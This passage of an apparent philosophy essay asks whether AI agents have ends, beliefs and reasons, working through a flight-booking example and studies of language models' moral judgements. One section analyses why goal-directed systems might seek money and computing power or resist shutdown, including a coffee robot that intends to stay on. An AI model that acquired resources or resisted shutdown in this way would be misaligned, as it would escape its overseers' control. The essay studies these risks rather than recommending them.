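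The fare program does well by these standards. The total it calculates determines the booking, and that total changes when the traveller gets a visa. If the program isn't deliberating, the most likely explanation is that the weighing isn't its own, because an engineer chose the penalties and the program can't question them. But "its own" is no easier to define here than it was for Fischer and Ravizza's mechanisms. Korsgaard thinks that when you deliberate, it is as if there were something over and above your desires that chooses between them. Railton denies that there is any such thing. He thinks you are the organised whole of your thoughts, emotions and desires, and that thinking is yours if it is part of the working of that whole.

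On Railton's picture, being shaped by training does not in itself prevent an artificial system from deliberating, since upbringing shapes people too. We would have to ask whether the weighing is connected in the right way with whatever else the system believes and wants, if it believes or wants anything. McAninch's test of answerability would be easier to apply. Suppose we tell the agent that it has been counting every foreign-language website as a sign of a bad airline. If it agrees that this is a poor reason but does the same thing with the next booking, it resembles Frank. If it stops, it resembles Robert, at least for as long as the correction is kept in its input or elsewhere.

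Even a system that resembles Robert in this respect might be working on somebody else's question. The traveller wants to know which flight to take, and she will be the one stranded if the answer is wrong. If the agent has no aims of its own, its paragraph could still be part of *her* deliberation, as a friend's list of pros and cons would be.

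## Whether learning systems have ends and beliefs

If an AI agent has no ends of its own, it has no reasons on desire-based accounts like Mark Schroeder's. On value-based accounts it could still have reasons, but on both kinds of account subjective reasons require beliefs. So we need to know whether learning systems have ends and beliefs.

### Four things people call a system's goal

Suppose a company trains a flight-booking agent by having it make thousands of practice bookings. After each one, an automatic check gives a reward of 1 if the agent has booked the cheapest flight and 0 if it hasn't. By chance, the cheapest flight is always at the top of the practice lists. The company then releases the agent, and a traveller asks it for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. At least four things might be "the goal" here:

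| Sense of "goal" | In this example | Where we would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The highest possible average reward in practice | The developers' training procedure |
| Reward signal | The 1 or 0 after each practice booking | The feedback to the training algorithm |
| Instruction | "Book the cheapest flight to Lisbon" | The model's input |
| What the behaviour pursues across situations | The flight at the top of the list | The agent's dispositions |

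While every website sorts its flights by price, we can't tell from the bookings whether an agent's behaviour is directed at choosing the cheapest flight or the first one listed. If one site sorts by departure time and the agent books an expensive flight at dawn, we learn that its behaviour was directed at choosing the first flight listed, which nobody asked for.

An objective, a reward or an instruction isn't automatically an end of the agent. The objective is what the developers want their training procedure to achieve. The reward changes the agent during training, but the agent doesn't receive it afterwards. An instruction is text, which a system can process without adopting it as an aim, just as an actor can read out an order without obeying it. If an agent reliably did whatever its user asked, its end would be to carry out her request, and it would book a cheap flight today because that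 is what she wants.

The best candidate for a system's end is the outcome its behaviour tends toward across situations, because someone's ends should affect what she does when circumstances change. But tending toward the same outcome isn't enough for having an end, since a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever you release it without wanting to be there.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions:

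- *Goal-directedness:* the system pursues some states and avoids others.
- *Autonomy:* it can start acting without a prompt, and its behaviour owes more to learning than to its designer's knowledge.
- *Efficacy:* it affects the world without someone else acting for it.
- *Planning:* it makes choices that depend on one another over time.
- *Intentionality:* it can act for reasons.

A system can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, a language model that can only answer prompts with text lacks efficacy, while the same model connected to a payment form has some.

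For Dung, goal-directedness is the most basic dimension, because a system without goals isn't an agent. He sets a low standard for it, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. We can predict a chess program's moves by supposing it wants to capture the queen, but we learn nothing about a pocket calculator by supposing it wants to get its sums right. Dung adds that these goals don't exist only in the observer's mind, because the patterns in the behaviour are real.

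By this standard the booking agent has a goal, although we might be wrong about which one. Dung says that we can sometimes usefully interpret systems trained by reinforcement learning as trying to maximise reward. On that interpretation, our agent should find the flight its developers would have rewarded, but this prediction fails when a website sorts flights by departure time. We predict the agent's behaviour better if we assume it aims for the flight at the top of the list, so that is the goal we should attribute to it.

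Bacteria also meet this standard, since they reliably avoid harmful chemicals. If having a goal in this sense were enough for having a desire, then on Schroeder's account bacteria would have reasons to swim away. Most people would take this to show that the standard is too low, though you could instead accept that bacteria have such reasons.

Dung describes a higher degree of goal-directedness, which psychologists call goal-directed control. A system with this kind of control represents how valuable different outcomes are, separately represents which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses both to work out what to do. A system under *habitual* control has only learnt which actions tend to go well in which situations.

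Experimenters can tell goal-directed action from habit by making an outcome less valuable. Suppose a rat has learnt to press a lever for food, and experimenters then make the food sicken it while keeping it away from the lever. When the rat next sees the lever, it should press less if it was pressing to get the food, but carry on for a while if it was pressing out of habit. We could test the booking agent similarly by telling it that the traveller's employer will pay any fare and that she would like to arrive rested. An agent that books cheap flights out of habit would still book one. If it switched to a more comfortable flight, that would be some evidence of goal-directed control, though we would want to try other changes in case it had only learnt a separate response to the word "employer".

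### Learning from what happens next

Patrick Butlin thinks that whether a system has a goal depends on how it came to behave as it does. His *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) begins with Fred Dretske's theory of agency. Suppose a bird enters a certain internal state whenever there are red pellets in front of it. It pecks at some and finds them tasty. It learns to peck when it is in that state, partly *because* the state occurs when red pellets are present. On Dretske's theory, the state now represents red pellets, and the pecking it causes is an action.

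Butlin objects that too many systems would then count as agents. AlexNet, an influential program from 2012, sorts pictures into a thousand categories. In training, it assigns a probability to each category for a given picture, then adjusts its connections after receiving the correct label. It develops an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas and causes it to answer "panda", so it meets Dretske's conditions. But it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Like a heart, it has a *function* but no goal.

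According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to *instrumental value*. Its answer has no effect on which picture comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing in order to be able to do another. Systems trained by reinforcement learning can, because their outputs affect their later inputs and the training favours high total reward over a series of steps.

Butlin illustrates this with a method called Q-learning, in which the system keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward each action will eventually lead to. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of an error:

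error = R + γQ(next) − Q(current)

R is the reward the system just received, Q(current) is its estimate for the action it just took, and Q(next) is its estimate for the best action now open to it. The number γ makes later rewards count a bit less.

Suppose a booking system can either book at once, which earns a reward of 2, or read a file of visa rules first. Reading earns nothing, but a booking made after reading earns 10. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at 0, and let each correction remove the whole error (real systems usually correct only part of it). The first time the system reads the file, the error is 0, so its estimate for reading doesn't change. It then books and receives 10, so its estimate for booking after reading rises to 10. The second time it reads the file, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Its estimate is now 9 for reading and at most 2 for booking at once, so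 it will read first, although reading has never earned it a reward directly.

According to Butlin, an agent is a system that responds selectively to its inputs because of a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value in this way. On his view, all agents have goals, and nothing else does. The system doesn't have to keep learning, so it is still an agent after its developers stop training it.

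It follows that two systems can behave identically although only one is an agent. If we trained a second system to copy the Q-learner's choices, giving it the correct answer after each attempt, its training wouldn't depend on what its choices led to. This gives Butlin a principled reason to deny that the lookup table is an agent, since it also copies its answers from another system. But he also has to accept that if a perfect replica of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp, it wouldn't immediately be an agent. This is a serious drawback, because if the replica felt thirsty and walked towards a stream, it would be natural to say that it wanted a drink, whatever its history.

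### Are language models agents on this view?

Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. When we use such a model, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but in training the next word always came from the text. The model therefore had no opportunity to learn to produce one word for the sake of what it could do afterwards. This seems right. Dung suggests that such a model is trying to predict text accurately. If it were, you might expect it to steer its own output towards text that is very easy to predict, but nothing in its training would have taught it to do that.

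Developers now train most models further, and whether such a model is an agent under Butlin's definition depends on the details. Suppose they reward a model for single answers that people like. Butlin doesn't specify whether to count each word or the whole answer as one output. If we count each word, the model's early outputs affect its later inputs, and the reward depends on the whole series. If we count the whole answer, the model resembles a system for choosing among slot machines, which Butlin says is not generally an agent because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

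The case is clearer for an AI agent that practises tasks with many steps, such as searching for fares, opening a file and filling in a form, and receives a reward at the end. Its early steps affect what it reads next, and training reinforces them because they lead to the reward. By Butlin's standard such a system has goals, but one that has only learnt to imitate records of successful bookings doesn't, even if it makes the same bookings.

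Butlin warns that an agent can have a goal, in his sense, without having it in mind. The Q-learner's estimate of 9 for reading the file contains no information about *why* reading is worth 9. So the Q-learner may have a goal without representing anything that counts in favour of what it does.

### Acting on a model of the world

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that *model-based* systems have a stronger claim to act for reasons than systems that store only a value for each action. A model-based system learns what each action leads to and how good the results are, and searches ahead for the best course. A model-based booking system would represent that the traveller will be turned away if they take the cheap flight, and would avoid the flight on that basis. Butlin thinks we can reasonably say that such a system acts for reasons, because it represents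 facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals.

Dung objects that Butlin has only described goal-directed control, and that reasons must belong to the agent as a whole. When you pick up a cup, your brain uses predictions about the effects of muscle commands, but you aren't aware of these predictions and can't reflect on them, so they are not your reasons for moving your fingers as you do. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing or revising them accordingly. He presents these conditions as sufficient, and leaves open whether there are less demanding ways for a system to make reasons its own.

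The example of the cup shows that searching ahead isn't always enough for having reasons. But we recognise the muscle predictions as merely part of you because there is also a person who wants coffee. If a booking system's search combines everything the system represents about flights, visas and the traveller, there may be no larger agent of which the search is merely a part. The muscle predictions might then fall short because they draw on too little of what you represent, rather than because they lack reflection. This would fit better with the case of Huckleberry Finn, who acts for a good reason although his reflection tells him not to.

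*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even *model-free* systems like the Q-learner can have intent, and likens them to fast, unreflective human thinking. People do act intentionally without planning ahead. But a skilled driver who brakes without thinking can usually say what she braked for, because she also has beliefs about the road.

### What would it take to believe something?

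Dung borrows an account of belief that Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak designed to apply to animals as well as people. On this account, a believer's information must be separate enough from its motivation to combine with different wants and with other information. The information must also have some structure, with parts that stand for things and their properties. Finally, the believer must be able to take in new information, sort it, and revise its existing information in light of new evidence.

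In variant B of the flight case, the AI agent has read the visa rule. If it believes what it has read, it should also be able to use the rule to answer the traveller's questions about documents, plan a trip for her colleague with a different passport, and warn her about a train journey through the same country. If it then reads that the country has dropped the rule, its answers, plan and warning should all change together. Language models can often use and update information in this way, unlike a sensor that switches off a boiler.

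Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) point out in *Transforming Agency* that if thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world, as many philosophers have held, it is difficult to deny that language models think. Someone who reads that it will rain and knows what umbrellas are for concludes that she should take one, and models can make the same inference. On this view, it doesn't matter that they haven't seen the sky, because her inference doesn't depend on looking at it either.

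Keshet gives a reason to doubt that models have beliefs. A model might assert in one conversation that you ought to keep your promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but we can usually show them the contradiction and see which claim they give up. If an agent says yes when we ask politely whether the visa rule applies, but says no when we ask in capital letters, it may have no settled belief about the rule. Having beliefs is a matter of degree, and a system might have them about some subjects and not others.

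### Reasons why a robot moves

Even a system with beliefs and ends in these senses might not act for reasons of its own. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, applies the distinction between explanatory and motivating reasons to robots. A robot's programming and surroundings together explain its behaviour, but this leaves open whether the robot can act on considerations that it regards as favouring its action.

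A robot may have beliefs even though an engineer can explain everything it does without mentioning them. A neuroscientist may one day explain everything Sandis does without mentioning his beliefs, and Sandis will still have acted for reasons.

The question matters to people who want machines to make serious decisions. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that moral judgement isn't a procedure a computer could carry out. The other is that even a weapon that always made the right decision wouldn't make it for the right reasons. If a soldier holds his fire because the man in front of him is surrendering, and a machine holds its fire because the man's arms are up, we may well think the machine's decision lacks something.

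It is hard to say what the machine lacks. It could be consciousness, but Semler, in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a being could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without being conscious. Or the machine's response may be too narrow. If it would fire on a man too badly hurt to raise his arms, it isn't responding to the fact that he is no longer a threat. That would be a good objection to this machine, but not to every possible machine.

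### Keshet's argument from meaning

Keshet's objection is more general. His conclusion is about moral responsibility, and he argues for it as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the sort of free will that responsibility requires.
4. Systems based on transformers, the network design behind most language models, lack both features in premise 2, and so lack this free will.
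5. So these systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

*Intentionality* here means being about something. When you see a dog and think "There is a dog in the yard", your thought is about the dog, and it has this meaning for you. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality, and others call it original. A thermometer that displays 22°C has only *derived* intentionality, because its display is about the temperature only for the people who read it. A thermometer that gives the wrong reading is faulty, but it isn't mistaken in the way you would be if there were no dog.

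A being could have reasons without being morally responsible, as young children seem to. But premise 4 matters here on its own, because a system whose states mean nothing to it presumably has no beliefs or ends. Keshet argues that models learn how words go with other words but have no access to what the words refer to. He thinks adding pictures and sound doesn't help much, because models that handle them still rely mostly on text.

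Two of the objections Keshet considers are relevant to this premise. The first, which he takes from Dennett, is that a system has beliefs and desires if it is useful to treat it as having them. Keshet replies that this explains how we predict behaviour, but doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. That seems fair, but Dennett's followers would deny that there is any further fact about whether they do, and Keshet needs to say what that fact consists in.

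The second objection comes from *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, if something in the agent is produced by evidence about visas and works with the agent's aims to produce sensible bookings, it is a belief about visas, whether the agent is made of neurons or silicon. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs isn't enough to make a system's states meaningful for it. But functionalists don't claim that it is. They think the processes between input and output matter too, so they can deny that a lookup table has beliefs.

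Dretske's theory supports a more positive answer. The bird's internal state is about red pellets because of how the bird learnt, and would be about them even if nobody ever studied the bird. If this is right, training could give a machine's states a meaning that doesn't depend on its users. That meaning might not be the one we hoped for, since a state in a model trained only on text may correlate with the word "visa" rather than with visas. But if an agent has learnt from bookings that failed when travellers lacked a visa, its states have had some connection with visas themselves. Keshet's argument is therefore stronger against a model trained only on text about travel than against an agent that has learnt by arranging it.

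### Is sampling choosing?

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a program picks one, often at random according to those probabilities. Keshet argues that this randomness makes the output less predictable but isn't choice, and doesn't make the system the author of what it produces.

He is right about this, but it doesn't follow that the system chooses nothing. Suppose the model gives the cheapest flight a probability of 90% before reading the visa file and 2% afterward. The random draw didn't cause that change. If there was a choice, it lay in whatever the model did with the visa rule, and the draw only added noise. We could remove the noise by always taking the most probable option, and we would still have to ask whether the system had chosen. Keshet knows that users can do this, so his argument depends on his claim that everything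 before the draw is mere statistical association.

As part of his evidence for that claim, he says that training teaches a model to predict the next piece of existing text, and that sampling happens only afterwards. This is true of the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, however, the model samples its own outputs during training, and the results determine how it changes. Butlin thinks goals arise from this sort of process, though it doesn't prove that the model understands anything.

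### Whose ends are they?

One view is that the system pursues something, but only on someone else's behalf. *Machine Intentions*, which resists this view, likens it to the distinction between original and derived meaning. On this view, a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if its behaviour surprises the designer. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, similarly hold that AI systems only optimise goals that people specified in advance. They compare such systems to people whose upbringing was so oppressive that they can't question the values it gave them.

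The first-on-the-list agent is a counterexample to the claim that people specify a system's goals. Its developers never mentioned the top of the list and didn't want the agent to aim for it. The comparison with an oppressive upbringing suggests that the system is not autonomous, but a system can have ends without being autonomous. Someone raised to believe that she must always obey her father may not be living her own life, but when he asks for tea, she makes it for a reason. Beth also stayed late at the office for a reason, even though brainwashers had changed her values overnight.

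Barandiaran and Almendros set requirements that have more to do with life. They draw on theories that trace the mind back to living bodies, and give three conditions for autonomous agency:

- *Individuality:* the system produces and maintains itself through its own activity.
- *Normativity:* it generates its own norms or goals.
- *Interactional asymmetry:* it is the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its surroundings.

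A bacterium meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs itself, so some things are good or bad for it, and it moves itself towards food. Barandiaran and Almendros think a language model fails the first two conditions because its activity doesn't produce or even affect it, and its goals come from elsewhere. They think it partly fails the third because it waits for a prompt. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to leave himself notes about what he was trying to do.

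The first condition may be a good test of whether things can go well or badly *for* a system. But on Schroeder's account, the being that wanted to count blades of grass had reasons even though nothing was good or bad for it. The comparison with the hero of *Memento* is also awkward for a sceptic, because viewers don't doubt that he has ends, even though he needs his notes to pursue them for more than a few minutes.

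### What has changed since 2024

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, reached their negative verdict in a different way. They wanted conditions that a machine could in principle meet, so they didn't require life or consciousness. On their view, what an agent does always depends on its accessible history, its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act, which it can extend) and its surroundings, and its actions change these in turn. It must also be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. A capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone may begin trying to crack open anything it finds.

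Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil examined two systems from 2023. Coscientist used GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments. It had only four tools, for searching the web, reading manuals, running code and controlling laboratory equipment, and it kept no memory from one experiment to the next. The other system was a simulated town whose characters each had a language model and a growing record of what had happened to them. One character invited others to a Valentine's party, and some of them changed their plans for the day. These characters had a history and could form new plans, but they could act only within the simulation. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggested combining the two designs, and thought such a system might exist by the time their article appeared.

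The tool-using agents of 2025 and 2026 go a long way towards this:

| Element | Coscientist in 2023 | Later tool-using agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible history | Lost after each experiment | Notes and files that can last between tasks, if developers allow it |
| Adaptive repertoire | Four fixed tools | New tools through shared standards, and programs the agent writes itself |
| Surroundings | The web and a laboratory | Websites, company systems and other agents |
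| New goals | Steps towards the task set by the user | Longer chains of steps, but little clear evidence of new final ends |

Some of this was already under way when Barandiaran and Almendros surveyed the field. They described systems that summarise their own past, correct their own plans and work with other agents. They also described a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. They warned that small errors add up over many steps, and that agents still did far worse than people on tests of long tasks. That warning soon became dated, since the best agents can now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours.

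Running for a long time without help doesn't settle whether a system has ends of its own. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil distinguish a system that keeps itself going from one whose actions are *authentic*, meaning that they reflect what the individual system has learnt and experienced. A laboratory that runs experiments for a month without help is the first kind, and so is an agent that works on a program all night but retains nothing from that job when it starts the next.

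The last row of the table is the hardest to judge. An agent asked to book a flight may decide to find out the visa rules, which is a new goal in one sense, but it will presumably drop that goal if the traveller cancels. If it kept studying visa rules after the cancellation, we would have better evidence that it had acquired an end that nobody gave it. An agent can have ends without being able to acquire new ones, though, so failing this test would not show that it has no ends.

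### Do ends give a system reasons to gain resources?

If an agent does want to get the traveller to Lisbon, then on Schroeder's account it has reasons to do what would help, which might include applying for a visa. Many people in AI safety worry about where this leads, because money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any purpose. It may therefore seem that a system with almost any end has reasons to acquire money and computing power and to resist being switched off.

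Whether an agent's end gives it a reason to get more money depends on what counts as promoting that end. Suppose an agent has £400 to book a traveller's flight, which costs £250. Another £1,000 won't make the traveller any more likely to arrive. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the fare will rise above £400 before the agent can book, which leaves a 99% chance of success. Borrowing more money in the traveller's name would guarantee that the agent could pay, but would carry a 3% chance that she would find out and cancel the trip. Borrowing would therefore lower the chance of success to 97%, so the agent's end gives it no reason to borrow.

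It would be different if the agent wanted to make as many bookings as possible. However many it had made, more money and computers would probably let it make more, and being switched off would stop it. Ends with no natural stopping point therefore give a system much broader reasons to gain resources than ends it can finish.

A more abstract argument is that we should expect most systems to prefer having more options, whatever they want. Imagine a system that must go through one of two doors. The first leads to one outcome, and the second leads to a choice of three others. If we know nothing about what the system wants, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 75% chance that it does best by taking the second door. But this probability reflects our ignorance of what the system wants. If its favourite is behind the first door, the extra options give it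 no reason to take the second. Developers also don't choose a system's ends at random, so we can infer little from the 75% about any particular system unless we know how training shapes what it wants.

On a value-based account, a system that wanted to fill the world with airline tickets would have no reason to do so, or to seize the money it would need, because the result would be worthless. That isn't very reassuring, because the system might seize the money anyway, just as people sometimes act on considerations that don't favour what they do. But on this account, the harm to the money's owners is a reason for the system not to take it, whatever the system wants, provided that it can respond to such reasons.

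## Whether considerations guide what language models do

An agent can have an end and still do what serves that end for an unrelated reason. For example, it might aim to get the traveller to Lisbon but avoid the unsuitable flight only because of the airline. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for which outcomes an agent acts to bring about. In the simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

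Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. But he would still want to start it if Alice's car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy her car.

Ward and colleagues also imagine a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If there were going to be beans in the kitchen whatever the robot did, not fetching them would be just as good, so it intends to get the beans. Likewise, if it were going to stay on whatever it did, ignoring people who tried to switch it off would be just as good as resisting them, so it intends to stay on, even if coffee is its only goal.

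In the flight case, suppose the cheapest flight costs £250, a direct flight costs £340, and the agent chooses as if getting the traveller to Lisbon were worth £500. The traveller has no visa, so she won't arrive if she takes the cheapest flight.

| Option | Value as things stand | Value if either flight would get her there |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest flight | 0 − 250 = −250 | 500 − 250 = 250 |
| Direct flight | 500 − 340 = 160 | 500 − 340 = 160 |

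The agent books the direct flight, which is worth 160. If the cheapest flight were also certain to get her there, it would be worth 250 and the agent would book it instead, so the agent intends her to arrive. It doesn't intend to spend £340, because raising the cheapest fare to £340 wouldn't make that flight more attractive. The agent in variant D would still avoid the cheapest flight if it were certain to get her there, and would book it only if a different airline operated it, so it intends to avoid the airline.

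An intended outcome isn't a motivating reason. The test covers only what the agent can bring about, which excludes the visa rule. But if the agent avoids the flight so that the traveller will arrive, and the rule would stop her from arriving if she took it, the rule is the obvious candidate for the agent's reason.

People often act for several outcomes at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she wouldn't give for any one of these alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes such that, if Alice were guaranteed all of them, not giving would be just as good as giving. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but that isn't in the set, so she doesn't intend it.

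### When behaviour reveals intention

What someone intends depends on how she sees the situation. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian. We can't easily tell how a language model represents its situation, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test. Under this test, a system intends an outcome if it behaves differently when we guarantee that outcome in advance.

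Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition under two conditions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it does what best satisfies its own preferences however we change its situation. It must also choose one course over another only when that course is strictly better. No real system is perfectly optimal. The proof also assumes that the agent has preferences, so passing the test can't show that it has any. A thermostat leaves the boiler off if someone has already warmed the room, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent.

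The test gives a sensible result for CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it hadn't been going there to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek help. But merely mentioning an ambulance might change the answer, and they did not test a message that mentioned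 one without saying it was coming.

In another trial, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. If the user said "apple" instead, it went on hinting. This is better evidence because it shows GPT-4 wasn't just responding to the name of any fruit.

The last trial shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, much as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the name led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than it had before, relative to being helpful.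 Either way, the added sentence did more than tell GPT-4 that the user already had the knowledge, so the refusal isn't good evidence that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Each trial was a single exchange, so we can't infer much from them about how often GPT-4 behaved like this.

### Harm by action and harm by default

More recent experiments use many more cases, but most of these experiments change something that arguably shouldn't matter. For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying in the road in pain. A friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, he is waiting for you to tell him to, and you decide whether to have him do it. In the second, he is about to kill it, and you decide whether to stop him.

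A model that thinks the deer should die ought to answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A model that thinks it should live ought to answer the other way round. If a model answers no to both, it leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other. Lee and colleagues call this *omission bias*, and they call answering yes to both *action bias*. They tested eight models:

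| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of connections. The larger model did better in each of the three families that had two sizes, though models of different sizes may also differ in their training. None of the eight is among the most capable models of 2026.

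These dilemmas were also unusually hard. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each candidate dilemma as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher, and kept those on which the simulated philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On average, the eight models answered no to both versions of about 30% of the selected dilemmas and about 12% of a sample of the rejected ones.

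It isn't clear that answering no twice is a mistake. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so for them it matters whether the friend is already about to act. You might also think you have less right to overrule a friend than to decline to give him an order. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better. A model that consistently gave weight to the difference between doing and allowing could be responding to a reason, even though its answers led to different outcomes.

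Another explanation is that some models just tend to say "no". In every question, "no" meant leaving things as they were, so a preference for the word would look the same as a preference for inaction.

Lee and colleagues also varied how the models arrived at their answers. Asking a model to reason first, or to state a moral principle and then apply it, made omission bias less common on average and consistent answers more common, but it also increased action bias. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best case against it made omission bias more common. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered no may then rationalise that answer. If so, the effect of considering the pros and cons depends on whether the model has already answered.

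### What the wording contributes

To separate a model's view from its preference for a word, we need to vary the two independently. Huang (2026) did this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on twenty moral dilemmas over 1.35 million trials. He asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, in separate conversations, whether they opposed it. He also switched the order of the possible answers.

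Let p₁ be the probability that a model endorses the course of action when it has to say "yes" to do so, and p₂ the probability when it has to say "no". Huang calculates two quantities:

view = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull = p₁ − p₂

If a model answers "yes" 20% of the time when asked whether it approves of something, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes it, its view is 0.2 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.1, which is slightly favourable. Its pull is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, a strong tendency to say "no" to either question. Someone who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model was firmly against.

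Without reasoning first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" was printed before "no". Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the answer word and −0.21 to its position. GPT-5.6-Luna had a pull of only −0.08 without reasoning, and looked unbiased. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant which answer, Luna had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. It tended to agree both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed the same action.

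Reasoning before answering often reduced bias. It brought Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting Huang tested. All of Claude Opus 5's biases were small when it reasoned as much as possible. But a model may not reason when asked to. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its low reasoning setting, produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

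Other superficial changes can affect models' answers. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that models' preferences in dilemmas about self-driving cars varied with the language of the prompt.

Huang's other results suggest that these models have moral views, not only habits of answering. He asked the models to rate each course of action on a scale, using 24 different wordings, and differences between the dilemmas accounted for 79% to 97% of the variation in the ratings. He also let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify them. These decisions agreed well with the ratings (typical correlation 0.87).

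Wording has the most effect when a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with an equation:

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's view according to its ratings, from −1 to 1, and m is how far the wording shifts it. The number s measures how gradually the model's answers change from one side to the other, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the result into a probability. If m and s are both 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) endorses the course of action 73% of the time with one wording and 27% with the other. If θ is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%.

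This makes the bias look less damaging. A person who finds two restaurants equally good might pick whichever is first on the list and still have reasons for avoiding a bad one. But for some of the models with the largest biases, Huang estimates that m is about 0.4, so wording could decide cases that are some way from a tie. The equation also means that a model could appear unbiased because it strongly favored one option in every dilemma. The evidence against bias is stronger for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, because the answer word had almost no effect even though the model was nearly undecided about 17 of 18 dilemmas.

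Huang tested different models from Lee, so we can't work out how much of the omission bias was a preference for answering "no". Huang also never changed the story within a dilemma. His ratings show that models distinguish between the dilemmas, but the dilemmas differ in many ways, so we can't tell which facts affected the ratings.

### Changing a fact that matters

Fewer experiments change one relevant fact and hold everything else fixed. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, gave language models moral dilemmas and then added a personal relationship or social pressure. He set the models to produce the same output for the same input, so that chance couldn't explain a change of answer. Porter concludes that the models can adjust their choices to new information and to inconsistencies they identify.

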